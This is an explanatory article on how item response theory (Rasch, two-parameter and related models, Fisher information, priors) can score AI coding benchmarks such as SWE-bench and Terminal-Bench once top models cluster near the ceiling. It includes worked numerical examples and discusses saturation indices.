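# Item response theory and the ceiling problem in AI coding benchmarks

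## How coding benchmarks are scored and how they reach a ceiling

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical formulas, called response models, for scoring exams. It uses a table of who passed and who failed each question to estimate how able each test-taker is, how hard each question is, and how sharply each question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Educational testers have used it for decades. AI evaluators have recently started applying it to coding benchmarks, which test how well AI models write software, because the strongest models now solve nearly every problem in several of these benchmarks. When five models score between 95 and 97%, the score is a poor guide to which is best.

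### Problems, tests, scaffolds and runs

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems, each with automatic tests. A language model such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5 reads each problem's instructions and writes code. A program then runs the tests and records a pass or a failure. The score is the share of problems solved.

Early benchmarks required very little code. In HumanEval, from 2021, the AI model reads a docstring (a short description of what a function should do) and writes that one function. DemandSphere, a software vendor that tracks such scores, reports that most models score above 90% on it.

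The SWE-bench family is closer to a programmer's job. Each problem is a bug report or change request from a real project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The AI model has to find the relevant code among all the project's files and write a patch. Unit tests then check whether the patch works. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 problems reviewed by human experts.

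Terminal-Bench consists of command-line problems that range from system administration to machine learning. One problem is to train a text classifier on Yelp reviews, with a file smaller than 150 megabytes and at least 62% accuracy on a hidden set of reviews. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), which introduced version 2.0, describes 89 problems, each with its own computing environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests. An answer that fails any test gets no credit.

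An AI model on its own can only produce text. To let it open files, run commands and try again after an error, evaluators wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, prompts and a loop in which to act. The model and scaffold together make an agent, and SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench scores are for the whole agent. The scaffold's effect on the score is hard to predict. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a results page from a company that tests new AI models, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 76.4% with a scaffold named Terminus 2 and at 57.3% with OpenAI's own Codex. Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard, which uses the same 89 problems, shows the reverse order, with 83.4% for Codex and 78.2% for Terminus 2. Differences in settings and software versions presumably explain the reversal. *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that its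 scores rose significantly after an upgrade of scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026.

A run is one attempt at one problem by one respondent, meaning the person, AI model or agent taking the test. The same agent can pass a problem in one run and fail it in the next, because language models generate output partly at random. Evaluators therefore often repeat the whole test and average the results. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard calls for five runs per problem and shows a margin of error of about two points beside each score.

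### Ceiling, floor, saturation and stagnation

Every exam distinguishes well between respondents only within a certain range of skill. Respondents at the floor solve almost nothing and those at the ceiling solve almost everything, so at either end respondents of quite different skill get nearly the same score. SWE-bench began at the floor. Codesota's *SWE-bench*, a page from a site that collects benchmark results, records that Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the problems in October 2023. A somewhat worse AI model would have scored about 1%, a difference of only about one percentage point.

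Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when its top scores cluster near the ceiling, but for years they had no agreed way to decide when that had happened. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top AI models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. A new kind of AI model may still score well above the others on a stagnated benchmark and make it informative again, but a saturated benchmark leaves no room for such a lead. Neither definition refers to human performance, because AI models can exceed it and still differ measurably from one another.

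Akhtar and colleagues then turn the idea into a number between 0 and 1:

1. Take the five best scores on the benchmark, from s₁ (the highest) down to s₅.
2. Estimate the standard error of each score, SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff). This is the textbook formula for the uncertainty of a share, except that n_eff, the effective test size, replaces the number of problems n. It equals n^α, with α set to 0.5, so a benchmark of 500 problems counts as if it had about 22.
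3. Combine the errors of the first and fifth scores: SE_Δ = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²).
4. Divide the gap between the two scores by that error to get the normalised range, R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ.
5. Compute the saturation index, S = exp(−R²).

If the first and fifth scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls quickly towards 0. The study classes saturation as very low below 0.01, low from 0.01, moderate from 0.3, high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

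Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) is a good example because the company ran all the leading AI models with the same minimal scaffold. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Terra ranked fifth with 95.4%. The gap is 0.016, or eight problems out of 500. With n_eff = √500 ≈ 22.4, the combined error is √((0.97 × 0.03 + 0.954 × 0.046) / 22.4) ≈ 0.057. R is 0.016 / 0.057 ≈ 0.28, and the index is exp(−0.08) ≈ 0.92, which is very high saturation.

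Akhtar and colleagues took the unusual step of shrinking the test size in the formula because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the plain formula would have made the largest look unsaturated simply because of their size. Without this adjustment (α = 1), the formula uses the ordinary standard error, and the same two SWE-bench scores give R ≈ 1.32 and an index of about 0.17, which falls in the low bin. The gap is still smaller than 1.96 standard errors, so the usual 95% test can't distinguish the two AI models. A benchmark can therefore have a low index and still be unable to rank its top models.

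The formula also has no term for the ceiling. It uses the best observed score in place of the highest possible one, so the index can be high whether scores have neared the maximum or stalled well below it. LiveBench, a general benchmark with regularly refreshed questions, gets an index of 0.99 in the study although its leaders score only about 79%. The leaderboard in *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, published by Snorkel AI, a data company that helps build the benchmark, runs from 64.8% in first place to 57.9% in fifth, on 66 problems. The formula gives it 0.92, the same as SWE-bench Verified, although the best agent still fails a third of the problems. The bunching on Terminal-Bench 4.0 has much to do with the small number of problems, and adding more of the same kind would help separate the agents, though it would help far less if they were scoring around 97%.

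### Which benchmarks saturate

To see how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, then added others from highly cited papers and some of under-represented types. They kept the 60 text-only benchmarks that had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard, including HumanEval, SWE-bench, LiveCodeBench and two versions of Terminal-Bench. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties of each benchmark, such as its age, who wrote the questions and whether the test data were public.

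Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. LiveCodeBench, which collects new programming problems over time, had an index of 0.77, and its top five scores were within 3.9 points of each other, so adding new problems does not by itself prevent top scores from bunching together.

Benchmarks more than five years old were saturated more often (54.5%) than those released in the previous two years (42.9%). The second figure is perhaps more striking, since it means that benchmarks often saturate within two years. The raw age trend is not statistically significant, but when the researchers fitted all the properties together, age and test set size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the index includes the number of questions and automatically falls as that number rises.

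Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, and a few, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, had stayed unsaturated for years. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average, which makes the comparison less reliable. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference. Akhtar and colleagues treat this as evidence that secrecy does not protect a benchmark, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that it has no effect. Multiple-choice and free-form benchmarks saturated at similar rates. Multilingual benchmarks were 16 months younger on average than English-only ones, and they no longer looked more durable once the researchers accounted for this.

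The count of 29, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks, reflects the chosen settings as much as the benchmarks themselves, but the ranking is fairly stable. Benchmarks with crowded top scores, like SWE-bench, sit at one end and exams that are far from saturated sit at the other, and changing α from 0.5 to 1 leaves a rank correlation of 0.92 between the old and new orders. Under that change, however, only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) keep their bin, and using three top scores instead of five keeps 48.3% in place, though most of the moves are to a neighbouring bin. Raising α can only lower the index, so a count based on ordinary standard errors would be 29 or below, probably well below.

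### How the coding benchmarks filled up

After HumanEval, the SWE-bench family was the next to approach its ceiling. Claude 2 scored 1.96% on the original set, and by April 2026 Codesota listed a record of 87.6% on the Verified set. OpenAI had already abandoned Verified by then. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that AI models had seen its problems in training, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Vals AI kept testing models on Verified until September, when the top score reached 97.0%, and then archived the benchmark as saturated.

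Scores on SWE-bench Pro were at first much lower than on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored above 70% on Verified but solved only about 23% of Pro. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, a newer test of production-quality code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. How close Pro now is to its ceiling depends on which score is used. In October 2026, Morph (2026), a vendor of coding tools, listed three different best scores: 61.5% on the public problems under a standard scaffold, 51.5% on a private set of commercial code, and 89.9% among results reported by AI developers themselves.

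Terminal-Bench has gone through this cycle faster, and its maintainers now plan for it. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes the May revision, which repaired 28 problems, after which each problem was solved by at least one agent. Two months later, the maintainers released version 3.0, explaining that many of the old problems were saturated and that leaderboard scores had come to fall within a narrow range.

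| Version | Released | Problems | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | under 65% at release (*Terminal-Bench*) |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 87.6% in October 2026 (Vals AI) |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 34.4% at release (Terminal-Bench) |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 64.8% in autumn 2026 (Snorkel AI) |

The last two rows make progress look faster than it was. Version 4.0 removed eight problems, repaired about twenty and gave agents a flat eight hours per problem. Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been slightly ahead, rose only from 34.4% to 37.3%. Because the two models gained different amounts, scores can't be converted between versions by adding a constant.

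Harder problems separate models' scores again. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0. But replacing the benchmark each time to keep up with models takes a lot of work. More than 100 people wrote and reviewed problems for version 3.0, and the best score on its successor passed 60% within about two months.

The alternative is to get more out of existing problems. A total score gives every problem the same weight, even though a problem that all the leading models solve doesn't help compare them. As a rule of thumb, Terminal-Bench's maintainers already count a problem as saturated when every AI model of the latest generation solves it in five runs out of five, and version 4.0 dropped two problems for this reason. Item response theory instead estimates the difficulty of each problem. Can these estimates keep a hard benchmark useful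 after its total score stops separating the leading models, or do they only show more precisely that the benchmark can no longer separate them?

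## How item response theory turns passes and failures into ability, difficulty and discrimination

A percentage score depends on which problems are in the test, as the jump in scores between Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 showed. It also counts every problem equally. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that some questions sharply separate AI models, while others are easy or hard for nearly all of them.

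A percentage score can mislead because it ignores how hard the questions are. For *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) showed people pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. About 1,000 crowd workers answered each of two sets of 90 pairs. From their answers, the researchers estimated how hard each pair was and how well it separated people by ability, and they kept the 124 pairs that passed their statistical checks. A neural network they tested was right on 96.5% of the easier "follows from" pairs, but ranked at the 45th percentile of the crowd workers because nearly everyone found those pairs easy. It was right on only 78.9% of the harder "contradicts" pairs, yet ranked at the 96th percentile.

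*Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) lists a 2013 use of item response theory in language processing, in which Hopkins and May ranked machine translation systems from human judges' comparisons. Lalor and colleagues, whose work came later, believed they were the first to bring the theory into the field. Researchers have since replaced the human test-takers with AI models, and evaluators now do the same with coding benchmarks.

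### The response models, from one parameter to four

Psychometricians call a test question or problem an item. Each item has a curve that shows how the probability of solving it rises with ability. In the 1940s the statistician D. N. Lawley used the cumulative bell curve for this (Chen, Li and colleagues, *Item Response Theory*, 2021). Most later work uses the logistic curve, which has nearly the same S shape and a simpler formula.

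The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a respondent solves a problem, θ (theta) is the respondent's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. P depends only on the difference between θ and b. When they are equal, the probability is 50%. A respondent whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and one whose ability is three units above has a 95% chance. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing).

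Truong and Koyejo (2025) note in *AI Measurement Science* that Rasch's 1960 formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952, which ranks competitors from the results of their contests and underlies the Elo ratings of chess players and chatbots. In Rasch's version, the contest is between a respondent and a problem.

All Rasch curves are equally steep, but real problems differ in how sharply they separate respondents. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook set out a general theory of such curves, and in the same year Allan Birnbaum published a version with a second number for each problem, its discrimination a:

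P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

In the two-parameter logistic (2PL) formula, a problem's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If one agent is half a logit below a problem's difficulty and another is half a logit above it, their chances of success are 38% and 62% when a = 1. When a = 2 they are 27% and 73%, so the result is much stronger evidence of which agent is better. When a = 0.5 they are 44% and 56%. In a coding benchmark, low discrimination could come from tests that pass or fail at random, or from a problem that depends on an obscure fact unrelated to general programming skill.

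Birnbaum also dealt with multiple-choice exams, where a student who knows nothing will still get some questions right. The three-parameter version has a lower limit, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four answer options, c might be about 0.25. The difficulty b is then the ability at which a respondent has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, halfway between c and 100%, instead of a 50% chance. Coding benchmarks can usually do without c, because an agent that doesn't know how to fix a bug is very unlikely to write a patch that passes the tests by luck. Weak tests that accept wrong patches are an exception. Even Lalor and colleagues, whose workers had only three labels to choose from, found no significant guessing on any of the pairs they kept.

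The last addition is an upper limit, d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Barton and Lord proposed the four-parameter model in 1981 to account for able students who make careless mistakes. They rescored thousands of students on four exams with d set to 0.99 and then 0.98, and concluded that the changes were too small to matter in practice, as *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* recounts. For about two decades afterwards, most testers regarded the model as a theoretical curiosity.

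Coding benchmarks offer a better reason to include an upper limit on the probability of passing. If a hidden test calls a function by a name that the instructions never mention, even a perfect programmer would pass only when they happened to choose that name. The upper limit might then be 0.6 or 0.2, far below anything Barton and Lord tried. Faulty problems are common, as the repairs to Terminal-Bench show.

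The upper limit also changes how much a failure counts. *On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data* (Robitzsch, 2022) gives the weight of each result at a given ability as the slope of the curve divided by P(1 − P). In the two-parameter version, this weight equals a at every ability. For a problem with a = 1, no guessing and an upper limit of 0.9, the weight falls to about 0.33 when an agent's ability is three logits above the problem's difficulty. A strong agent's failure on a faulty problem therefore counts against it about a third as much as it would in the two-parameter version.

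However, c and d are hard to estimate. Robitzsch is not very worried about this for international school tests, which have more than 10,000 students, but a coding benchmark may have a few dozen agents. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), which calls the upper limit "feasibility", fitted all four versions to language-model benchmarks and found that adding parameters did not consistently improve the results. For code, the two-parameter version seems a reasonable starting point, with an upper limit added for problems whose tests look suspect.

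### A small example

Suppose four AI models each attempt five problems once. In the table, 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure. We invented the difficulties and discriminations, and for now we take them as known. The last two columns give each model's most likely ability under the Rasch and two-parameter formulas.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Score | Ability, Rasch | Ability, two-parameter |
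|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.93 | 2.35 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.59 | −0.34 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.93 | −1.86 |
| Difficulty b | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | | | |
| Discrimination a (two-parameter only) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | | | |

To find Model B's ability under Rasch, we try different values of θ. Each value implies a probability of success on each problem. We multiply the probabilities of the observed results (three passes and two failures) to get the likelihood of Model B's results at that ability. At θ = 0, for example, the likelihood is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.207.

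| Ability tried | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Likelihood, Model B | Likelihood, Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.207 | 0.028 |
| 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.224 | 0.030 |

The likelihood is highest at 0.59. We can check this by adding the five probabilities, which at the best estimate sum to the number of problems the model solved. Here 0.93 + 0.83 + 0.64 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 3.00. If the sum were lower, the model would have done better than its estimated ability predicts, and we would raise the estimate.

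Model C also solved three problems, but it failed problem 3 and solved problem 5, the hardest. Its results are less likely than Model B's, as the last column shows. Because Model C's likelihood is 0.135 times Model B's at every ability, both likelihoods peak at the same place and the two models get the same ability estimate. Under Rasch, the total score holds all the information about ability, regardless of which problems a model solved. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic.

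Under the two-parameter formula, the sufficient statistic for ability is the sum of the discriminations of the problems a model solved. Model B gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and Model C gets 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Problem 3 separates models sharply, so failing it is strong evidence against Model C. Solving problem 5 is only weak evidence in Model C's favour, because even weak models have some chance of solving it. The two models' estimated abilities differ by about one logit.

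Model C gets no extra credit in either version for solving the hardest problem. When all respondents attempt the same problems, the weights depend only on discrimination, not on difficulty. If we swapped the discriminations of problems 3 and 5, Model C would come out ahead of Model B. Difficulty matters when respondents take different tests, since solving three of five hard problems implies more ability than solving three of five easy ones.

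In practice, nobody knows the difficulties and discriminations beforehand. Software has to estimate them from the same table, using the likelihood of all the results together:

L = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ Pᵢⱼ^yᵢⱼ × (1 − Pᵢⱼ)^(1 − yᵢⱼ)

Here i indexes the respondents, j indexes the problems, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. L is the product of the probabilities of the 20 results in the example. With the Rasch values above, it is about 0.0007. It is small because there are over a million ways to fill in the table, and it is useful only for comparison with the L that other parameter values give. Fitting programs search for the abilities and problem parameters that maximize L, or use a variant of L that averages over the possible abilities.

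### A scale with no natural zero or unit

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty in the example would leave every probability unchanged. Model B would have an ability of 10.59 and problem 3 a difficulty of 10, but the difference would still be 0.59. We therefore couldn't determine which set of numbers is right from any amount of data.

The two-parameter formula leaves the unit open as well. We can double all the abilities and difficulties, halve all the discriminations, and again get identical probabilities. In general, for any number m and any positive number s, the following change has no effect on the predictions:

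θ → (θ − m) / s, b → (b − m) / s, a → s × a

So whoever fits the response model has to choose a zero and a unit for the scale. Chen and colleagues describe the usual choice in educational testing, which is to give the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Alternatives are to make the difficulties average 0 or to set one problem to a fixed value. In the example above, making the difficulties average 0 sets the zero, and making the discriminations multiply to 1 sets the unit.

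An ability estimate therefore has meaning only relative to this choice. In the study by Lalor and colleagues, an ability of 1.2 meant 1.2 standard deviations above the average crowd worker. If an evaluator centres the scale on AI models instead, 0 is the average of the models in the table, and adding ten strong new ones lowers the estimates for the rest. Abilities from separate analyses can be compared only if the analyses share some problems or respondents. Discriminations can also be on different scales, because some papers, including Takayama and Shimizu's, multiply a by about 1.7 to bring the logistic curve close to the older bell-curve version, so a discrimination of 1 in those papers is about 1.7 in the formulas here.

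Choosing a zero and a unit for the scale is normally enough to determine all the parameters, but *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) proves that it is not enough if some discriminations are zero or if all respondents have the same ability. For example, if five leading models are equally able, each problem gives us only one success rate, say 80%. That rate fits both a steep curve with its difficulty just below the models' ability and a shallow curve with its difficulty far below it. This makes it hard to calibrate problems on a group of nearly identical frontier models.

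### What the response models assume

The formulas work only if several assumptions about the respondents and the problems hold, and all of them are questionable for AI models that write code.

- A single ability accounts for the results, and it stays the same throughout the test. Two agents with the same θ must have the same chance on every problem, even if one is better at web development and the other at system administration.
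- Once we know a respondent's ability, its result on one problem tells us nothing more about its result on another. Psychometricians call this local independence. Ten bug reports from the same software project could easily violate it, because an agent that misunderstands the project may fail them all.
- The chance of success rises with ability. Lalor and colleagues found a sentence pair whose curve did not rise all the way, and they removed it.
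- A problem has the same difficulty and discrimination for everyone who attempts it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reading test with a passage on a topic that boys or girls know better. The equivalent in coding is a problem that one AI model saw in training and another did not.
- Respondents are independent of one another. This is plausible for a thousand strangers on the internet. Takayama and Shimizu warn that related language models may break it.

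A problem's difficulty also depends on its exact wording. *TaskEval* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024) tested five AI models on two code benchmarks, using 18 new prompts for each problem. One problem asked for a function that writes a database query. All five models solved it with the benchmark's own prompt, which included an example of the right output. But across the 18 new prompts, its estimated difficulty was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is quite hard.

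No real test meets all these conditions exactly. Robitzsch considers a single ability implausible even for school exams and treats θ as a convenient summary of the results, without claiming that one underlying trait exists. How far a test can depart from the conditions before θ becomes misleading is an empirical question, and evidence from school exams may not apply to AI models.

### Should every problem have the same slope?

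The two-parameter version includes Rasch's as a special case, so it always fits the data at least as well. Even so, psychometricians have argued for decades about which version to use, and their argument bears on how to rank the best AI models.

Rasch's supporters think that a comparison between two respondents should not depend on which problems they took. Rasch's formula has this property, which he called specific objectivity. Models A and B differ by 1.33 logits, so the odds that A solves a problem are 3.8 times the odds for B on all five problems. Under the two-parameter formula, the odds for A are 2.3 times those for B on problem 5 and 26 times on problem 3, so how much better A is depends on the problem.

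Andrich (1998), a leading advocate of Rasch's approach, adds that when discriminations differ, the order of difficulty can depend on who takes the test. In the example, Model D has a 5% chance of solving problem 4 and a 13% chance of solving problem 5, so problem 4 is harder for it. For Model A, the chances are 79% and 54%, so problem 5 is harder.

The Rasch school holds that a test's problems must have equal slopes before its results count as measurements. Andrich (2002), in *Understanding resistance to the data-model relationship in Rasch's paradigm*, says that the case for the Rasch model does not depend on its fitting any data set. If a problem doesn't fit the model, the tester should find out why, then repair or discard the problem.

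Those who fit slopes reply that a formula should describe the data. As Truong and Koyejo summarise their case, problems differ in discrimination, no real data set fits Rasch perfectly, and throwing out the problems that don't fit wastes information. That loss is serious for a benchmark as small as Terminal-Bench 4.0. The statistician Harvey Goldstein also accused Rasch's followers of being unwilling to explore beyond their formula. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, answered that Rasch analysts routinely check how well each person and question fits and look for signs of a second ability. Truong and Koyejo favour testing whether Rasch fits and using something more complex only when it doesn't.

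Robitzsch compared 11 response models on the 2009 results of PISA, an international school test, using 13,000 students from 26 countries. Letting the slopes vary improved the fit considerably, but then adding a guessing parameter hardly helped. The choice of response model had little effect on countries' average reading scores. On a scale with a standard deviation of 100, a country's average varied by 2.4 points between models, and by 7.7 at most. The choice mattered more for the weakest and strongest students within each country, which is a concern for AI evaluation because most of the interest there is in the strongest systems.

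Robitzsch defends equal slopes, even though fitting a separate slope to each question matches the data better. Test designers have some idea of how much each question should count, and fitted slopes replace their judgement with statistical weights. In a coding benchmark, the two-parameter formula gives the most weight to problems whose results agree best with overall ability, and these may not be the problems that matter most to software developers. Robitzsch also points out that anyone who chooses the two-parameter formula because it fits better should, by the same logic, prefer more complicated formulas that fit better still.

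I find this argument stronger than the one about specific objectivity, at least for code.

 

When all AI models attempt the same problems, Rasch abilities rank them exactly as their percentage scores do, ties included. Rasch's formula is still useful for comparing models that took different sets of problems, but it cannot separate two leaders that both solved 485 of the same 500 problems. Fitted slopes can separate them, as they did Models B and C. The new order is only as reliable as the slopes, which evaluators usually have to estimate from the results of a small number of AI models.

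## Why results near the ceiling say little, and what choosing problems can recover

Fitted slopes can break a tie between two leading agents only if the results depend on ability, which they barely do near the ceiling. When an agent has a 98% chance of solving a problem, a pass does little to distinguish it from a much stronger agent, which would almost certainly pass too. Fisher information measures how much a result helps to determine an agent's ability. Evaluators can estimate it for a problem before running it, which lets them choose the most informative problems.

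### The information in one result

To find the ability with the highest likelihood, programs usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns a long product into a sum. For one result y (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) on a problem with discrimination a, the slope of the log-likelihood is

a(y − P)

A pass pushes the estimate up and a failure pushes it down, and unexpected results push harder. With a = 1 and P = 0.98, a pass pushes up by only 0.02, while a failure pushes down by 0.98. The failure would be strong evidence, but it happens one time in fifty. Information is the average of the squared push over both outcomes:

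I = P × a²(1 − P)² + (1 − P) × a²P² = a²P(1 − P)

In *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, Briggs derives the same expression from the second derivative of the log-likelihood, which measures how sharply the curve bends at its peak. When the peak is sharp, only a narrow range of abilities fits the results well.

Information from separate problems adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much information.

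P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, so a problem is most informative for a respondent whose ability equals its difficulty. The table shows how quickly the information falls as ability and difficulty move apart.

| Distance between ability and difficulty (logits) | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

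A problem with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as four problems with a discrimination of 1 when a model's ability matches their difficulty. When the model's ability is four logits away, it gives less than a tenth as much information as one of those problems. The problems that best separate AI models are therefore the first to stop being useful as the models improve.

Guessing lowers the information further. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) gives the example of a question with a discrimination of 1.5 and a student whose ability is one unit below the question's difficulty. The question's information for that student is 0.34 without guessing and 0.14 if a student who knows nothing has a 20% chance of answering correctly.

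In coding benchmarks, accidental failures are the bigger worry. Suppose 2% of runs fail for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a crashed test environment. For an agent four logits above a problem's difficulty, with a = 1, the information in a result falls from 0.018 to 0.008. Real failures are so rare at that distance that a few accidental ones make them hard to detect.

### A hundred easy problems and ten hard ones

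Suppose an AI model takes a test of 100 problems under Rasch's formula. If every problem matches the model's ability, each result gives 0.25 units of Fisher information, so the total is 25 and the standard error is 0.2 logits. If every problem is four logits too easy, the model has a 98.2% chance of solving each one, and the total information is only about 1.8.

| Test | Chance of success | Information | Standard error | Gap needed to separate two AI models |
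|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 matched problems | 50% | 25.0 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 100 problems, four logits too easy | 98.2% | 1.8 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| The same 100 plus 10 matched problems | 98.2% and 50% | 4.3 | 0.48 | 1.3 |
| 100 problems, four logits too hard | 1.8% | 1.8 | 0.75 | 2.1 |

The last column gives the smallest difference in ability that a 95% test would detect between two AI models with the same standard error. Ten matched problems add 2.5 to the total information, more than the hundred easy problems combined. Each matched problem adds about as much information as 14 easy ones.

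Results near the floor are as uninformative as results near the ceiling, because P(1 − P) is the same for a 2% chance of passing as for a 98% chance. Nearly all the information near the floor comes from rare passes, so a few lucky patches could have greatly changed Claude 2's estimated ability on the original SWE-bench.

Near the ceiling, a single result can change a model's estimated ability a lot. On 100 equally difficult problems, going from 50 passes to 51 raises the estimate by 0.04 logits, while going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70, so one flaky test can look like a large improvement.

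Evaluators often argue for item response theory on the grounds that ability still distinguishes the strongest AI models when their scores bunch together at the top of a benchmark. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) draws this conclusion after finding that ability estimates stay spread out there. But the errors in those estimates grow too. If, for simplicity, all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are equally difficult, Claude Opus 5, at 97.0%, is 3.48 logits above that difficulty, and GPT-5.6 Terra, at 95.4%, is 3.03 above it. The gap of 0.44 logits has a standard error of 0.34, so it is 1.31 times its error. The gap of 1.6 percentage points in the raw scores is 1.32 times its error, which is almost the same.

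If the problems are all equally difficult, Opus 5's 500 results hold as much information as results on 58 problems matched to its ability. Under Rasch's formula, unequal difficulties can only lower that figure. If the model reached 97% by solving 485 trivial problems and failing 15 nearly impossible ones, hardly any of its results would depend on its exact ability.

Li and colleagues found evidence that ability rankings are steadier than score rankings. They split each benchmark randomly in half and compared the rankings from the two halves. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the rank correlation was 0.943 for raw scores and 0.981 for abilities. But those rankings cover AI models from nearly random ones to the best in the sample, so the correlation could be high even if the top five models were in a different order in each half.

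### Perfect and zero scores

An AI model with a 98.2% chance of solving each of 100 problems will solve all of them in about one test out of six. When it does, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of its ability, because higher ability raises the chance of solving every problem and so always raises the likelihood of a perfect score. If all the problems have a difficulty of 0, that likelihood is 0.16 at an ability of 4, 0.51 at 5 and 0.78 at 6, and it continues to rise towards 1 without reaching a peak. A score of zero also has no finite estimate, because its likelihood always rises as ability falls.

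Baker notes that scoring programs drop test-takers with perfect or zero scores from the analysis and print a row of asterisks in place of an ability estimate. In Briggs's example, 1,500 students answered 31 mathematics questions from a Colorado state test. The software returned infinity for the two students with perfect scores and minus infinity for the one who scored zero.

A perfect score still rules out low abilities, but it sets no upper limit on ability. In the example with 100 problems, a respondent below about 3.5 logits would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

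To get a finite number, evaluators add a prior, a distribution of plausible abilities that they assume before seeing the results. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives a curve with a peak, because the prior falls towards zero at extreme abilities. They report either the ability at the peak (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) or the mean of the curve (the expected a posteriori, or EAP, estimate). *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests AI models on medical questions, uses the mean because it stays finite and stable even for extreme results.

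The ability estimate depends heavily on the prior. For a perfect score on those 100 problems, a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 puts the peak of the posterior at 3.4 logits. Widening the standard deviation to 3 moves it to 5.2. The results are the same in both cases, so the 1.8-logit difference comes entirely from the evaluator's choice of prior. Two AI models with perfect scores get the same estimate under the same prior, so the benchmark can't account for any difference between their estimates.

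Priors also affect ability estimates for ordinary scores. Among the students in Briggs's example whose maximum likelihood estimates were finite, estimated abilities had a standard deviation of 1.16 without a prior and 0.92 with one. The prior pulled every estimate towards the average and moved those of the extreme scorers most.

### How an adaptive test works

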